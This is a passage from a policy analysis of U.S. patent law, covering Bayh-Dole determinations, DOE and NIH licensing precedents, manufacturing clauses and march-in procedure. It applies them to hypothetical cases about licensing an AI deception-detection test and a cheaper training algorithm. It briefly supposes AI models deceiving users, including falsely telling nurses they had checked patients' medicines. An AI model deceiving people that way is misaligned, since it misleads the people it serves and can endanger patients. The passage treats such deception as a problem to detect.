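The department had tried the same arrangement five years earlier for solid-oxide fuel cells, which generate electricity from fuel without burning it. It expected to spend about $350 million over ten years. Bajura (2000), who directed the National Energy Technology Laboratory, asked in *Approval of Exception Circumstance Determination for Inventions* for the determination to be approved within three days so that the terms could go into a call for proposals that was about to close. An agency planning AI research should start earlier, because applicants need to see the patent terms before they apply.

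The licence terms were almost the same as those for lighting, including the one-year offer, the nine months of talks and the right to sue. But the industrial partners gave more in return. Teams of fuel cell companies would pay at least half the cost of their own federally supported work and identify problems for the researchers to solve.

Bajura argued that sharing could work better than exclusivity. The companies would not reveal their technical problems if a competitor might own the solution. If every team could get a licence, the technology would go into the best designs rather than to the highest bidder, and companies would have less reason to spend money inventing around a patent. One non-exclusive licence might be worth less to a university than an exclusive one, but several together could be worth more.

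These reasons apply fairly well to AI safety. A developer that finds its model deceiving users may be reluctant to show researchers how it happened if a rival could get exclusive rights to the method for detecting the deception. The argument about royalties applies less well, because a developer might skip a safety test that costs money, while a fuel cell manufacturer needs parts that work.

### Objections from universities and small firms

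Universities were the most likely to object on principle. Bajura expected some to oppose any restriction on their patent rights "no matter how compelling the logic is". The department replied that universities could complain to officials or Congress, appeal within the department, or go to court, where it thought it could defend its decision. It also said it had asked for as little as it could, since researchers kept title, took on no obligations for their older patents, and could license other uses freely.

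That reply is reasonable but does not fully answer the complaint. A university that found a start-up willing to develop its lighting invention could not promise the start-up exclusivity in lighting until other members had their chance. Some inventions may need one committed company more than several interested ones. The department was betting that its members were the companies most likely to turn the research into products.

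Some small firms objected that they wanted to make products from their own inventions rather than license them to larger competitors. The department replied that they could apply to its Small Business Innovative Research programme, which the determination did not cover. That option works only if an agency has such a programme and funds the same kind of work through it. An agency that wrote a determination for AI safety research would need a similar alternative, or small evaluation companies might not apply.

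The department also expected some manufacturers to prefer doing their research in-house. It answered that no single company had all the best people, and that in-house research would use public money to buy the same equipment and run the same experiments several times over.

Existing commitments could also cause trouble, since a researcher might already have promised rights to another company. The department said it would try to accommodate such promises. This could come up often in AI, because companies sponsor a good deal of university research and their contracts may give them the first chance at a licence. A university should tell the agency about these contracts before accepting an award.

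### When NIH prevented patents

NIH has gone further than the Energy Department and has sometimes barred patents altogether. Ardizzone's clearest example is the Full-Length cDNA Initiative, run through NIH's National Cancer Institute. A cDNA is a DNA copy of the message that a cell uses to make a protein, and biologists use it to study what genes do. The grants barred researchers from applying for patents on their inventions and required them to release the sequences quickly. Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, argued that the collection would be most useful to researchers if it was available promptly and without restriction.

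NIH took a narrower approach to mutant mice. In its 1999 calls for proposals, it said it expected to rule out patents on mutant mice, embryos and sperm produced with the grants. Applicants could still seek patents on other things, such as laboratory instruments or methods of producing mutations, but had to explain how they would handle those patents. NIH also wanted researchers to put their materials and data in shared public collections, because other scientists would struggle to find them on dozens of laboratory websites. A later call, for research on development and fertility, also ruled out patents on newly discovered uses of existing mutant strains.

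The National Cancer Institute's chemical genetics programme covered inventions that could become either research tools or drugs. It made its chemical probes, small molecules that researchers use to investigate what a protein does, available without patent restrictions. Because other inventions, such as possible drugs, might need patents before anyone would develop them, the government gave the contractor back broad rights under the Act's usual terms, on condition that the contractor kept meeting the programme's goals for sharing.

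Some determinations favoured whoever supplied the researchers' materials. In service contracts on treatments for severe viral infections, NIH's infectious disease institute included or proposed terms that gave any invention using a supplier's material to the institute or the supplier it named. An AI developer might ask for similar terms before letting federally funded researchers study an unreleased model. Officials who wanted the resulting safety method to spread would have to weigh the value of that access against the risk that the developer would own the method. Other NIH determinations gave title to the government.

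An AI safety test is in some ways more like a mutant mouse than a drug. Many people need to use it, it is most useful when they all use the same version, and they may be able to use it without anyone first spending a large sum on development. A patent bar would save them from having to ask for a licence, but it wouldn't make researchers share what others need to run the test. NIH paired its bars with duties to release sequences and deposit mice, and an AI agency would likewise need to require researchers to release their code, test data and instructions.

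### What the determinations achieved

There is little evidence on whether these terms worked. The Energy Department called the fuel cell arrangement a pilot and promised to assess it after at least two years, before using the model in other programmes. When the department extended the model to lighting in 2005, Gottlieb's memo reported that neither the Commerce Department nor industry had raised concerns about the fuel cell terms. The memo gave no number of licences and did not mention the promised assessment. The lack of complaints could mean that companies were getting licences easily, or that few wanted one.

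The fuel cell determination was due for a second review after ten years. The Department of Energy's "current list" of determinations still includes both programmes, although their ten-year terms would have ended in 2010 and 2015 unless renewed. The list gives no renewal dates.

The widespread use of LED bulbs in homes is very weak evidence that the licensing terms helped, because companies outside the partnership, including many abroad, also developed the technology and brought down its price. To find out whether the terms helped, the department would need to compare the programme's patents with similar ones under the standard terms, measuring how many companies licensed each patent and how soon.

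Ardizzone describes the goals and terms of the NIH programmes but does not measure their results either. In 2020 Ardizzone was still recommending that Congress ask GAO to report on how all federal agencies had used determinations. The precedents therefore show that agencies can write and adopt sharing terms, but an official proposing a determination for AI should not claim that such terms have been proven to speed up the spread of an invention.

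### A licence clause for Case A

A determination can't undo the exclusive licence in Case A, because it works only through terms in the funding agreement. Suppose the agency had instead made one before awarding the grant. It might say in its statement of facts that several companies develop frontier models, that independent evaluators test them, and that a university could lawfully give one firm the sole right to use any method the grant produced. It would explain in its analysis why wide use of the method would do more for competition and public availability than an exclusive licence.

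The clause itself could follow the lighting model, with some changes for AI:

1. **Title.** The university keeps title to its inventions, subject to the terms below.
2. **Who qualifies.** Any company that develops or deploys AI models in the United States may ask for a licence, and so may any organisation that evaluates them.
3. **What the licence covers.** A licensee may use the method to test its own models or a client's. The university may license all other uses as it likes, including the sale of testing software.
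4. **Price.** Licences are non-exclusive and on reasonable terms. Nonprofit evaluators pay nothing.
5. **How long.** The offer opens when the university files its first patent application and lasts until the patent expires.
6. **If talks fail.** After 90 days without agreement, the applicant may start using the method. Either side may ask a court to set reasonable terms, which apply from the first day of use.
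7. **Later owners.** Anyone who acquires the patent, or an exclusive licence to it, must honour these terms.

The biggest change from the lighting programme is that the clause above opens the licence to everyone. That programme reserved its licences for members because they gave their time and expertise in return. An AI agency could likewise offer licences only to developers that let its researchers study their models. That would make the determination easier to justify, since the department's strongest argument was that manufacturers would not help without guaranteed licences. But it would exclude any developer that refused to cooperate, and officials may especially want that developer to run the test. Opening the licence to everyone avoids this, though the justification then has to rely more heavily on public availability and competition.

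The third term still lets the university sell one company an exclusive licence to market testing software, which might persuade that company to turn a research method into a reliable product. Other developers could buy the product or write their own version. The term is also easier to defend than a ban on all exclusive licences, under the rule that an agency should change the standard terms only as far as it needs to.

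The lighting offer could close a year after the patent issued. A safety test needs a longer offer, because a company that starts training frontier models three years later will need the test just as much. The longer offer would prevent the university from ever selling exclusive rights to the testing use, even if only one developer was interested. If the agency expected the method to need a lot of further work, it could instead let the university grant exclusivity when nobody else had asked for a licence within a year.

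Nine months of failed talks followed by a lawsuit would also be slow for AI, because newer models might make the test obsolete before a court ruled. Under the sixth term, the developer can begin after 90 days and argue about the price later. A small evaluator could keep testing and leave the university to sue for payment, whereas a manufacturer in the lighting programme had to bring the case itself. Because this goes beyond the precedent, the agency would need to explain why delay is a particular problem for safety tests. Universities might well object that the term weakens their bargaining position.

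As in the lighting programme, applicants enforce the clause themselves. To do so they have to know that the invention exists, so the agency should publish a list of the patents that come out of its programme. It should also ask the university early on whether the method depends on any of the university's older patents. The lighting programme left such patents out and hoped that owners would license them voluntarily. An AI agency could do the same, or ask its head to approve a narrow exception before the award.

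For some programmes, the agency could skip most of this by barring patents, as the cDNA initiative did. That would work well if developers could use the method straight from a paper and some published code. The licence clause makes more sense if a company would have to spend heavily to turn the method into something developers could rely on. When the agency doesn't know which is true as it writes the terms, which will often be the case, it could start with a bar and let the university ask for patent rights once there is an invention. The chemical genetics programme treated possible drugs in roughly this way.

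## Terms that keep technology in the United States

The Energy Department has also used determinations to keep technology from foreign companies, by owning it or by controlling where its owners and licensees make their products. Officials in Case C, who want to keep a cheaper way of training large AI models from rivals abroad, would look to these precedents first.

### Fields where the government takes ownership

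The oldest type of restrictive determination covers three fields: uranium enrichment, the storage and disposal of civilian nuclear waste, and security technology that the government classifies or that the Atomic Energy Act treats as sensitive. Under the patent clause in the Department of Energy's contracts with nonprofit laboratory operators, an operator must assign its inventions in these fields to the government unless it asks to keep one and the department approves. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Applicants and Awardees of DOE Financial Assistance* (2022), operators need this approval only where a determination changes their right to elect title. The department's later determinations on manufacturing do not change that right.

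Ownership gives the department the most freedom afterwards, because it can refuse to license the invention to anyone and can even choose not to patent it.

None of the three fields covers AI as such, so officials would need a new determination and would have to define its field before anyone had invented anything. Defining the field is fairly easy for uranium enrichment, which few organisations do and which the government already keeps largely secret. A field such as "methods that reduce the computing needed to train a model" would cover a lot of ordinary university computer science. Many researchers would probably turn down funding on those terms, and the department would struggle to show that it had changed the standard terms no more than necessary.

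### From clean energy to nearly all research

The Department of Energy's manufacturing terms grew out of a complaint that the United States paid for research while other countries made the products. In its *Determination of Exceptional Circumstances Under the Bayh-Dole Act for Energy Efficiency* (2013), the department noted that China had 711 working renewable-energy factories, five times as many as the United States.

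That determination let the department require a "U.S. Manufacturing Plan" from anyone applying for funding in energy efficiency, renewable energy or advanced energy technology. A company with a nearly finished product might promise to build it at a particular American factory. A university at an early stage could describe how it would look for licensees likely to manufacture in the country. In the department's example, the plan could count for as much as 30 per cent of an application's score. An award winner that broke its promise might have to repay the money with interest or give up its patents.

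The department made two more determinations in 2020, one for the cybersecurity of energy infrastructure and one for quantum information science. In the quantum programme it used a standard clause, the U.S. Competitiveness Provision, instead of a plan that each applicant wrote. In *Laboratory Contracting Under Quantum Information Science Technologies* (2020), the DOE Office of Science told laboratories to include the clause in every research subcontract they gave to a university or small firm under the department's new quantum research centres. Large companies could get similar terms by asking the department to waive its claim to their inventions.

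In June 2021 the Department of Energy extended the clause to nearly all its science and energy research. It pointed to solar panels, semiconductors and batteries, which American taxpayers had helped develop and which companies increasingly made abroad. It also cited an intelligence assessment from that April that named artificial intelligence among the technologies that "warrant extra attention". The department argued that the clause should be available for all of this research because nobody could predict which of it would matter next.

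This argument would justify covering any research in any year, although Congress reserved the power for exceptional circumstances. The department defended the determination by saying that it allows the clause but does not require it, so an office can leave it out of an award for basic science, and that contractors keep all their other patent rights. But the department also told applicants to expect the clause in most funding opportunities.

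### What the U.S. Competitiveness Provision adds

The Act already has a rule on American manufacturing, and the provision is much broader.

| | The Act's rule | U.S. Competitiveness Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Who must manufacture substantially in the United States | A licensee with the exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the country | The owner and every licensee, exclusive or not |
| Which products | Those for use or sale in the United States | All products, wherever the company sells them |
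| When the agency can excuse it | The owner has tried and failed to find a licensee likely to manufacture in the country, or domestic manufacture is not commercially feasible | Domestic manufacture is not commercially feasible; the department usually asks for other benefits in return |
| Penalty | The agency can march in | The department can take title |

The department said it had repeatedly seen companies avoid the Act's rule through its gaps. A university could license a battery non-exclusively to companies that made it abroad. A firm that invented a semiconductor with federal money could manufacture it anywhere, because it was the owner and not a licensee. The rule also did not cover a start-up that sold only to foreign customers.

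These gaps cover a fair number of licences. GAO's *Actions Needed to Assess U.S. Manufacturing Policy and Protect Technology* (2024) estimates that 110 of universities' 548 licences and options on department-funded inventions in fiscal year 2021 were non-exclusive. It also describes a battery technology from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that reached a Chinese company through a sublicence in 2017.

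Losing title is a severe penalty. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) set out the process for the department's current AI awards. The department gives notice, invites comments, and then issues a written finding of breach. If it also demands title, the owner immediately loses every subject invention under the agreement, including those unrelated to the breach. The owner gets no compensation and no licence to keep using them. If a licensee commits the breach, its licence becomes void.

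A company that cannot manufacture in the United States can ask for a waiver. The department rarely grants a complete one and prefers to negotiate. In 2020 a company wanted to make key parts of a photonics technology, which uses light to carry or process information, in China. After negotiation it agreed to manufacture in its American plants for six years, to stay out of China and other countries that the department considers a risk, and to return to the department before any later move of production.

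The department may consider, among other factors, whether the applicant will offer at least a non-exclusive license, on commercially reasonable terms, to others who accept the same provision. This is the most useful factor for officials who want a technique to spread, because an owner that needs permission to manufacture abroad has a reason to license its American competitors. The department can press for such licenses without using its march-in rights.

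### The fight over changes of ownership

When a company that held rights in an invention came under new control, the original 2021 clause suspended those rights until the department approved the change in writing. It did the same when an owner transferred title or exclusive rights. The department wanted to stop foreign buyers from acquiring American start-ups, or their patents in bankruptcy, and moving production overseas.

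Universities and investors objected that the clause gave a federal agency a say over the sale of a start-up, which is how investors usually expect to get their money back. A buyer choosing between two similar start-ups might well prefer the one whose patents needed no approval. Critics, including the Bayh-Dole Coalition, argued that licensees had been free to seek buyers for four decades, and that the Act already gave agencies enough control because their refusal of a manufacturing waiver could not be appealed.

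The department first tried to reassure people, writing in September 2021 that it did not intend to review licences routinely. In February 2022, AUTM, an association of university licensing staff, published survey results that still described exclusive licences as needing the department's approval. The department treated this as a misunderstanding, but the universities had read the clause correctly, because it suspended a transfer of exclusive rights until the department approved, whatever officials intended to do in practice.

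In April 2022 the department gave way on this point and sent stakeholders a revised clause (Department of Energy, 2022). The department described its manufacturing requirements as a minimum that it could modify or waive. A company that comes under new control must now keep complying and tell the department within six months. The department also said that it would not require approval of licences.

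According to the Department of Energy, the United States accounted for about 1 per cent of worldwide shipments of solar panels and 8 per cent of production of lithium-ion cells for electric vehicles, despite decades of federal research. These figures show that production went abroad, but they are weak evidence that gaps in patent licences caused the shift. The department itself called the reasons complex, and labour costs, foreign subsidies and existing supply chains could explain most of it. If they do, a stricter licence might leave a technology unused instead of bringing its manufacturing to the United States.

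### What GAO found

GAO surveyed 19 universities and the department's 17 national laboratories about the new terms. Several respondents expected a "chilling effect", and one laboratory reported that a foreign company with American factories had ended licence talks after learning of the terms. Several universities said they would probably patent fewer of the department's inventions because they might lose title if a licensee breached the terms. Fewer patents could defeat the terms' purpose, since a foreign company can make an unpatented invention abroad and sell it in the United States without permission.

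Nine of the 16 contractor-run laboratories and 11 of the 19 universities that responded said it was too soon to tell whether the terms would change their decisions to own or patent inventions. By August 2023, only eight of the laboratories and five of the universities had issued any licences under the terms.

Waivers were a more immediate complaint, because companies could not predict how long one would take or what they had to offer in return. Four laboratories reported that decisions took five months or less on average, while two others and two universities reported more than six months. For an AI method, a six-month wait would often have the same effect as a refusal. One university withdrew a 2015 request after more than six years of negotiation. The department had published only one example of an alternative benefit it accepted, and a laboratory told GAO that companies might not bother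 to apply.

The department had no plan for measuring whether the policy increased American manufacturing or discouraged licensing, and had relied mostly on anecdotes. Its officials reasonably replied that an invention can take five years or more to reach the market and that many other things affect where a company builds a factory. But they accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which included evaluating the policy and giving guidance on foreign ownership.

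GAO also found that laboratories and universities checked prospective licensees inconsistently, and that some did not watch for foreign takeovers after signing a license. Two years earlier, the department had given up its own power to approve takeovers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, may still review a foreign purchase for security risks, but its review does not depend on who paid for the research.

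The main terms have changed little since 2022, though the department has applied them more widely. In May 2022 it extended them to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and in March 2023 to the department's infrastructure programmes. The agreements it posted in July 2026 still cite the 2021 determination and call for notice of new ownership within six months.

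Some offices have added their own policies. By February 2025 the department's nuclear energy office expected national laboratories to grant exclusive licences only in "extraordinary circumstances" and to consult it first. IPWatchdog's *The Department of Energy's Technology Giveaway* (2025) attacked the policy. The policy is not a determination, and laboratories keep their legal right to choose licensees, but a laboratory operator that depends on the department for its contract has good reason to comply.

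### Manufacturing an algorithm

Neither the Act nor its regulations define "manufactured substantially in the United States". In 2021 the department decided to keep the phrase unchanged to preserve flexibility. People can argue about how much of a battery's assembly has to happen in the country, but it is unclear what anyone manufactures when the invention is an algorithm.

For a training method like the one in Case C, the best candidate for the product is the trained model. The provision covers products that a company produces "through the use of" an invention, and a training run produces a model. On this reading, the place of manufacture is the data centre where the model is trained, and an American company that used the method in Norway would be in breach.

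A company could dispute this on the wording of the standard patent clause, which distinguishes manufacturing a product from practising a process. It could also cite *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), in which the Federal Circuit held that a law against importing products made abroad by a patented process covered physical goods but not information. That decision concerned a different statute, but a model's weights are a file of numbers, and a judge might find the comparison persuasive. The department would therefore take a considerable legal risk if it seized a university's patents based on the first reading.

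Even the reading that favours officials would help them little in Case C, because the provision restricts where a company makes something but not whom it sells to. A Chinese-owned company with a licence could comply by training its model in Texas. Any licensee could train in the United States and then sell access to the model, or copies of it, anywhere in the world.

A safety test like the one in Case A may yield no product, only a finding about a model. Yet every licensee would have to accept the provision, and a developer with data centres in several countries might hesitate to sign a clause that nobody can explain. An office that wants a safety technique to spread would do better to leave the provision out of the award, as the 2021 determination allows.

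An office that cares where training happens could accept a U.S. Manufacturing Plan in place of the standard clause, as the determination allows. An applicant could promise in its plan that any commercial model using the method will be trained in American data centres, so both sides would know what counts as a breach.

### The Genesis Mission

The department's largest recent AI initiative, the Genesis Mission, uses a different kind of agreement. President Trump launched it through Executive Order 14363 to speed up scientific research with AI. Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) dates the order to 24 November 2025. The order required the Energy Secretary to set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation for the mission's inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. It did not specify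 who should own the inventions.

The first big funding call followed in March 2026, offering about $294 million across 21 topics. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), small teams can win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and larger teams roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams combine laboratories, companies and universities, and the department plans another competition in fiscal year 2027.

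All these awards are other transaction agreements, so neither the Act nor the 2021 determination automatically applies to them. The department includes the same terms anyway. Both versions of the patent clause in its sample agreements let the awardee keep title but include march-in rights, the U.S. Competitiveness Provision and loss of title for a breach.

Inventions made by the national laboratories on these teams come under each laboratory's operating contract with the department. That contract is a funding agreement, so the 2021 determination can apply to the inventions directly. A company and a laboratory on the same project could therefore have the same manufacturing obligation to the department for different legal reasons.

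Officials who want other terms can negotiate them with the awardee and do not need a determination. The sharing clause proposed for Case A could go into a Genesis award if the awardee accepted it. By contrast, under the department's current template for work between laboratories and their partners, the laboratory offers its partner an option to negotiate an exclusive licence in an agreed field.

#### Limits on foreign access

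The department also offers two sets of terms for data. Under the "open" set, it encourages awardees to publish their results. The "proprietary" set lets them keep data confidential for a period, and comes with the most direct restrictions on foreign access in any of the department's terms for AI:

- The awardee may not license its inventions, or give access to unpublished data, to an entity under the ownership or control of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus, or of a company subject to their jurisdiction, unless the department approves in writing.
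- For two years after the agreement ends, the same ban covers entities under any foreign ownership or control.
- Any transfer that breaks these rules is void. If an owner's financial trouble creates a serious risk that the technology will reach a country of concern, all access ends at once.

"Data" here means recorded information of any kind, so these rules can cover a model's weights, which a patent licence cannot. They also directly address who receives the technology, while the manufacturing provision addresses only where production takes place.

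But both bans exempt a free licence to the general public, such as an open-source release. The definition of unpublished data also leaves out anything researchers have shared without restriction at a conference. An awardee that cannot sell its algorithm to one company in Beijing can therefore post the code for every company there to download. The exemption makes sense if the department's main worry is a foreign firm getting an exclusive advantage from American research, but it is little help to officials who want nobody abroad to have the method.

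The template also requires teams that work with a national laboratory to coordinate before distributing what they make, and to test models and datasets before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen. Teams can withhold the riskiest ones. But an algorithm that makes training cheaper is neither a model nor a dataset, and its danger comes from what other people might later train with it. To subject it to the same review, officials would have to add it to the template by name.

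### Case C: owning the algorithm or keeping it secret

Suppose the laboratory in Case C reports its algorithm to the department before anyone publishes it. Under the 2021 terms, the operator can elect title, and may license the algorithm only to companies that agree to manufacture in the United States. It can also publish the method, which would let rivals abroad use it freely.

Suppose the department had made a determination that gave it title to inventions of this kind. It could patent the algorithm and refuse to license anyone. This would work to some extent in the United States, provided the patent was valid and the government was willing to sue developers who infringed it. Finding them would be difficult, though, when companies train their models in private. Foreign patents would add little, since a Chinese court seems very unlikely to order a Chinese AI company to stop using the algorithm.

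The patent would also disclose the method to everyone, because it has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to use it. An applicant that gives up patents abroad can avoid the usual publication after 18 months, but the method still becomes public when the Patent Office grants the patent. Refusing licences would therefore be worse than doing nothing for the purpose in Case C, because American companies would be the most likely to obey the restriction while their foreign rivals could read the instructions for free.

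Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows applications that might affect national security to the defence agencies and the Energy Department. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency needs to find only that disclosure might harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires.

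Someone who knowingly breaks an order can go to prison for up to two years, and an owner who discloses the invention can lose the right to a patent. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation for the damage the order causes. The department's standard patent clauses account for such orders by giving contractors extra time to file abroad once an order no longer prevents it.

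A secrecy order suits Case C much better than government ownership does and requires no special terms in the award, but it has serious limits. The review happens only if the researcher files a patent application. The order binds the applicant and others who know about it, but a company that independently discovers the same algorithm can use it. That could happen within months, since several well-funded laboratories are looking for cheaper training methods. While the order lasts, American developers can't learn the method either, unless the government permits the owner to tell them.

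Universities would also object strongly to secrecy orders, because many do not accept secret research on campus and students need to publish. The Genesis agreements are meant for unclassified research that awardees can release to the public, so a secrecy order on one of their algorithms would shock most teams. A national laboratory that already handles classified work could adjust more easily, which is a reason to place the most sensitive research there from the start.

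A secrecy order cannot make an algorithm secret again once it is online, and researchers may post a paper before the university's patent office has heard of the invention. If officials think a project might produce something they would want to keep secret, they need to agree with the researchers, before the work starts, on who will review a paper and how quickly.

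## Forcing a licence after the invention exists

An agency can still march in once an invention exists, even if it attached no special terms to the award. In Case A, a university has given one firm the exclusive right to a federally funded method for detecting deceptive AI models. If officials want other developers to have the method, march-in is the main power the Act gives them.

Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights*, the agency that funded the work can order the university, a later owner of the patent or the exclusive licensee to license a "responsible applicant", or grant the licence itself if they refuse. It must first determine that action is necessary on at least one of four grounds:

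1. The owner has not taken effective steps towards practical application of the invention in a particular field of use, or the agency doesn't expect it to take them within a reasonable time.
2. There are health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
3. Federal regulations set requirements for public use that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
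4. An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture substantially in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise and the agency did not waive it.

No court has interpreted these grounds, because no agency has used them. The most detailed guide is NIST's *Request for Information Regarding the Draft Interagency Guidance Framework* (2023), which contains the draft guidance on march-in and applies it to eight hypothetical cases. As of December 2025 NIST had no timetable for finishing the draft, and even a final version would not bind agencies, according to GAO. The draft is still useful as a list of the questions an agency would probably ask.

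### Practical application and reasonable terms

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms*, a company achieves practical application of a product by manufacturing it, and of a method by practising it. In both cases it must be clear that the invention is in use and that the public can get its benefits "on reasonable terms". An owner can therefore fail to achieve practical application by leaving an invention unused, or by using it while keeping the benefits from the public.

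There is disagreement over whether a high price alone makes the terms unreasonable. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, argues that a high price can't justify a march-in because the march-in section never mentions price. For a safety test, other terms could matter more. For example, the firm in Case A might insist on access to a developer's unreleased model or forbid an independent evaluator from publishing its results.

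The terms of a licence the agency orders must also be "reasonable under the circumstances". The statute doesn't set a royalty, but a new licensee should expect to pay one. The agency can order an exclusive or non-exclusive licence and limit it to one field of use. In Case A it could order non-exclusive licences for testing AI models and leave the firm with exclusive rights to all other uses, such as fraud detection at banks.

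### The procedure

An agency can start the process on its own initiative or after someone petitions it. The standard patent clause already lets it ask the contractor for a yearly report on how an invention is being used, including the date of first sale and the royalties received. An official investigating Case A should ask for this report first, since it may show whether the firm is doing anything with the method.

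The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of march-in rights* sets out what happens next:

1. The agency writes to the contractor, describes the problem and asks for an informal consultation. If the contractor doesn't reply within 30 days, the agency can go ahead without one.
2. Within 120 days of the consultation, the agency either starts a formal proceeding or tells the contractor in writing that it will not march in on the available information.
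3. To start the proceeding, the agency sends a notice to the contractor and to any later owner or exclusive licensee it knows of. The notice gives the facts behind the proposed march-in and the fields of use it would cover.
4. They have 30 days to object.
5. If the objections raise a genuine dispute over important facts, the agency holds a fact-finding hearing. The contractor can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses.
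6. The official in charge of the hearing sends written findings and a recommendation to the agency head or a delegate. Both sides have 30 days to submit written arguments, and the contractor can ask to argue in person as well.
7. The agency head or delegate decides within 90 days of the end of fact-finding or of the oral argument, whichever is later.

An agency that misses the last deadline cannot try again to march in on the same facts and reasons. Fact-finding has no deadline. The agency head must accept the findings unless they are clearly wrong. Proving one of the four grounds is not enough, because the agency head must also consider whether a march-in would serve the Act's objectives.

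The consultation took its present form in 2023, when NIST doubled the time for the agency's first decision from 60 days to 120. NIST hoped that fuller informal talks would sometimes make a formal proceeding unnecessary. The new rules apply to funding agreements signed after they took effect on 24 April 2023. For an older award, the agency can apply them only if the parties amend the agreement. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, did not follow the notice and consultation steps in a letter threatening Harvard's patents, according to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*

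Licensees can attend the consultation only if the agency invites them. In Case A the agency should invite the firm, because the university may not know why the firm has turned other developers away. Those developers have less opportunity to take part, since the agency must close any part of the proceeding that involves evidence on the invention's use, even to companies that want a licence. If the firm testifies that it offers the test to everyone, a developer it refused will not be there to contradict it.

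### Appeals

A contractor, inventor, later owner or exclusive licensee that loses has 60 days to petition the Court of Federal Claims, which reviews the agency's record and can uphold, reverse or change the decision. The statute gives no such right to a company that asked for a licence and didn't get one. Agencies must also have an internal appeals procedure, and NIST recommends that someone senior to the original decision-maker hear the appeal.

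Whether the new licensee can start work during an appeal depends on whether the agency follows the statute or the regulation. The statute suspends an order based on practical application or public use until all appeals are over, but not an order based on health or safety or on US manufacture. Under the statute alone, an agency that marched in to meet a safety need could issue licences at once. But the regulation suspends every decision against the contractor while an appeal is pending.

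Agencies generally have to follow their regulations, so an appeal would probably delay a licence whatever the ground for it. An agency might argue that Congress meant urgent safety licences to take effect immediately, and the contractor would reply that Congress left the procedure to the regulations. NIST could settle this by amending the regulation. Christian reports in *Should the DoD Go Marching-in?* that the law professors Arti Rai and Rebecca Eisenberg have proposed changing the statute to end the delays during appeals.

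### How long it would take

Suppose the funding agency in Case A writes to the university in early January 2027, and everyone uses all the time the rules allow.

| Step | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| University replies and the consultation takes place | 30 days | Early February 2027 |
| Agency decides to start a formal proceeding | 120 days | Early June 2027 |
| University and firm object | 30 days | Early July 2027 |
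| Fact-finding | No limit; assume four months | Early November 2027 |
| Written and oral argument | 30 days | Early December 2027 |
| Agency decides to march in | 90 days | Early March 2028 |
| Firm petitions the court | 60 days | Early May 2028 |
| Court rules | No limit; assume a year | May 2029 |

This adds up to about 28 months, not counting an internal appeal or a second round in the Federal Circuit. Sixteen of those months are assumed, and a complicated case could easily take longer.

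A determined agency could move much faster, because the time limits on its own decisions are maximums. If it held the consultation in the first week, sent the formal notice in the second and decided promptly after the hearing, it might finish in about seven months. It could also start before the patent issues. In one of NIST's examples, a company with only a pending application threatens to sue other makers of face masks as soon as it has a patent. NIST suggests this could support a march-in if the threat is deterring them.

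The leading AI companies release new models several times a year. By May 2029 the university's method would have to work on models several generations newer than those it was designed for. NIST treats a short product life as a possible reason not to march in. In an example about radio equipment for cars, it suggests that the expected arrival of better technology within a year could weigh against a licence. Applied strictly to AI, this reasoning would rule out most march-ins, since even the fast timetable takes more than six months.

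But a patent can stay useful for longer than the first program based on it. If the university's patent covers a general way of reading a model's internal activity, developers might still need a licence in 2029 for much newer versions of the test. If it covers a trick that works only on one type of model, the agency probably shouldn't bother forcing a licence.

### Has the firm done enough with the method?

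The practical-application ground probably fails if the firm in Case A sells a testing service to any developer that wants one. The firm need not sell software, because NIST counts a service that depends on the invention as a product. A start-up still building its service would also be fairly safe. In another NIST example, a large construction company asks for a licence to the patents of a 3-D printing start-up that has raised money but has nothing on sale after several years. In NIST's view, a competitor's ability to move faster doesn't show that the start-up is neglecting its invention.

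The ground is stronger if the firm has dropped the method, especially to protect its own product. NIST's example is a drug company that stops work on a university's psoriasis compound after winning approval for its own treatment. Something similar could happen in Case A if the firm already sold a different test for AI models. The university might be able to solve the problem itself, because licences typically set milestones and let the university take the invention back if the firm misses them.

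A harder case is an AI developer that licenses the method and uses it only on its own models. The developer is practising the method, and it could say that the public benefits from its safer models. The agency could reply that the test's benefit is knowing which models deceive people, and that the public now learns this about only one company's models. The agency's argument seems better, but a court might well think that using an invention successfully is enough.

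### Is deception by AI a safety need?

The Act doesn't limit "health or safety needs" to medicine. NIST applies the phrase to road signs in an example where traffic accidents have risen by 27 per cent. A company has used a federal grant to develop a coating that makes signs up to 75 per cent more visible, but it can't meet demand and has licensed only one manufacturer. By the same logic, there could be a safety need if AI models gave nurses false reports of having checked a patient's medicines for dangerous combinations.

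The agency would still need evidence. In the road-sign case, NIST suggests finding out how many accidents the coating has prevented, and considers a march-in premature without enough evidence that the coating helps. In Case A, the agency would have to show that models in use deceive people in ways that endanger them, and that the university's method catches cases that other tests miss.

It is less clear whether a warning about future models would be enough. The firm would argue that the statute covers only needs that exist now. The agency could answer that people already need a safety test before a serious accident happens, because waiting for one would defeat the test's purpose. This is a reasonable reading of "safety", but relying on forecasts alone would be a considerable risk for the agency.

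NIST also suggests consulting other agencies about the need. This would matter if the grant came from the National Science Foundation, which funds a good deal of computer science but does not regulate AI products. However, alternatives can count against a march-in even if they are worse than the invention, so the firm would point to the tests that developers already run.

The firm might also offer to test everyone's models. This offer would be more convincing than a similar promise from the coating maker, because a software company can serve more customers without building a factory. But developers might refuse to give the firm access to an unreleased model, particularly if a competitor owned the firm. The agency could then argue that the safety need is for a test developers can run themselves, which the firm's service does not provide.

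### Could a federal AI rule require the test?

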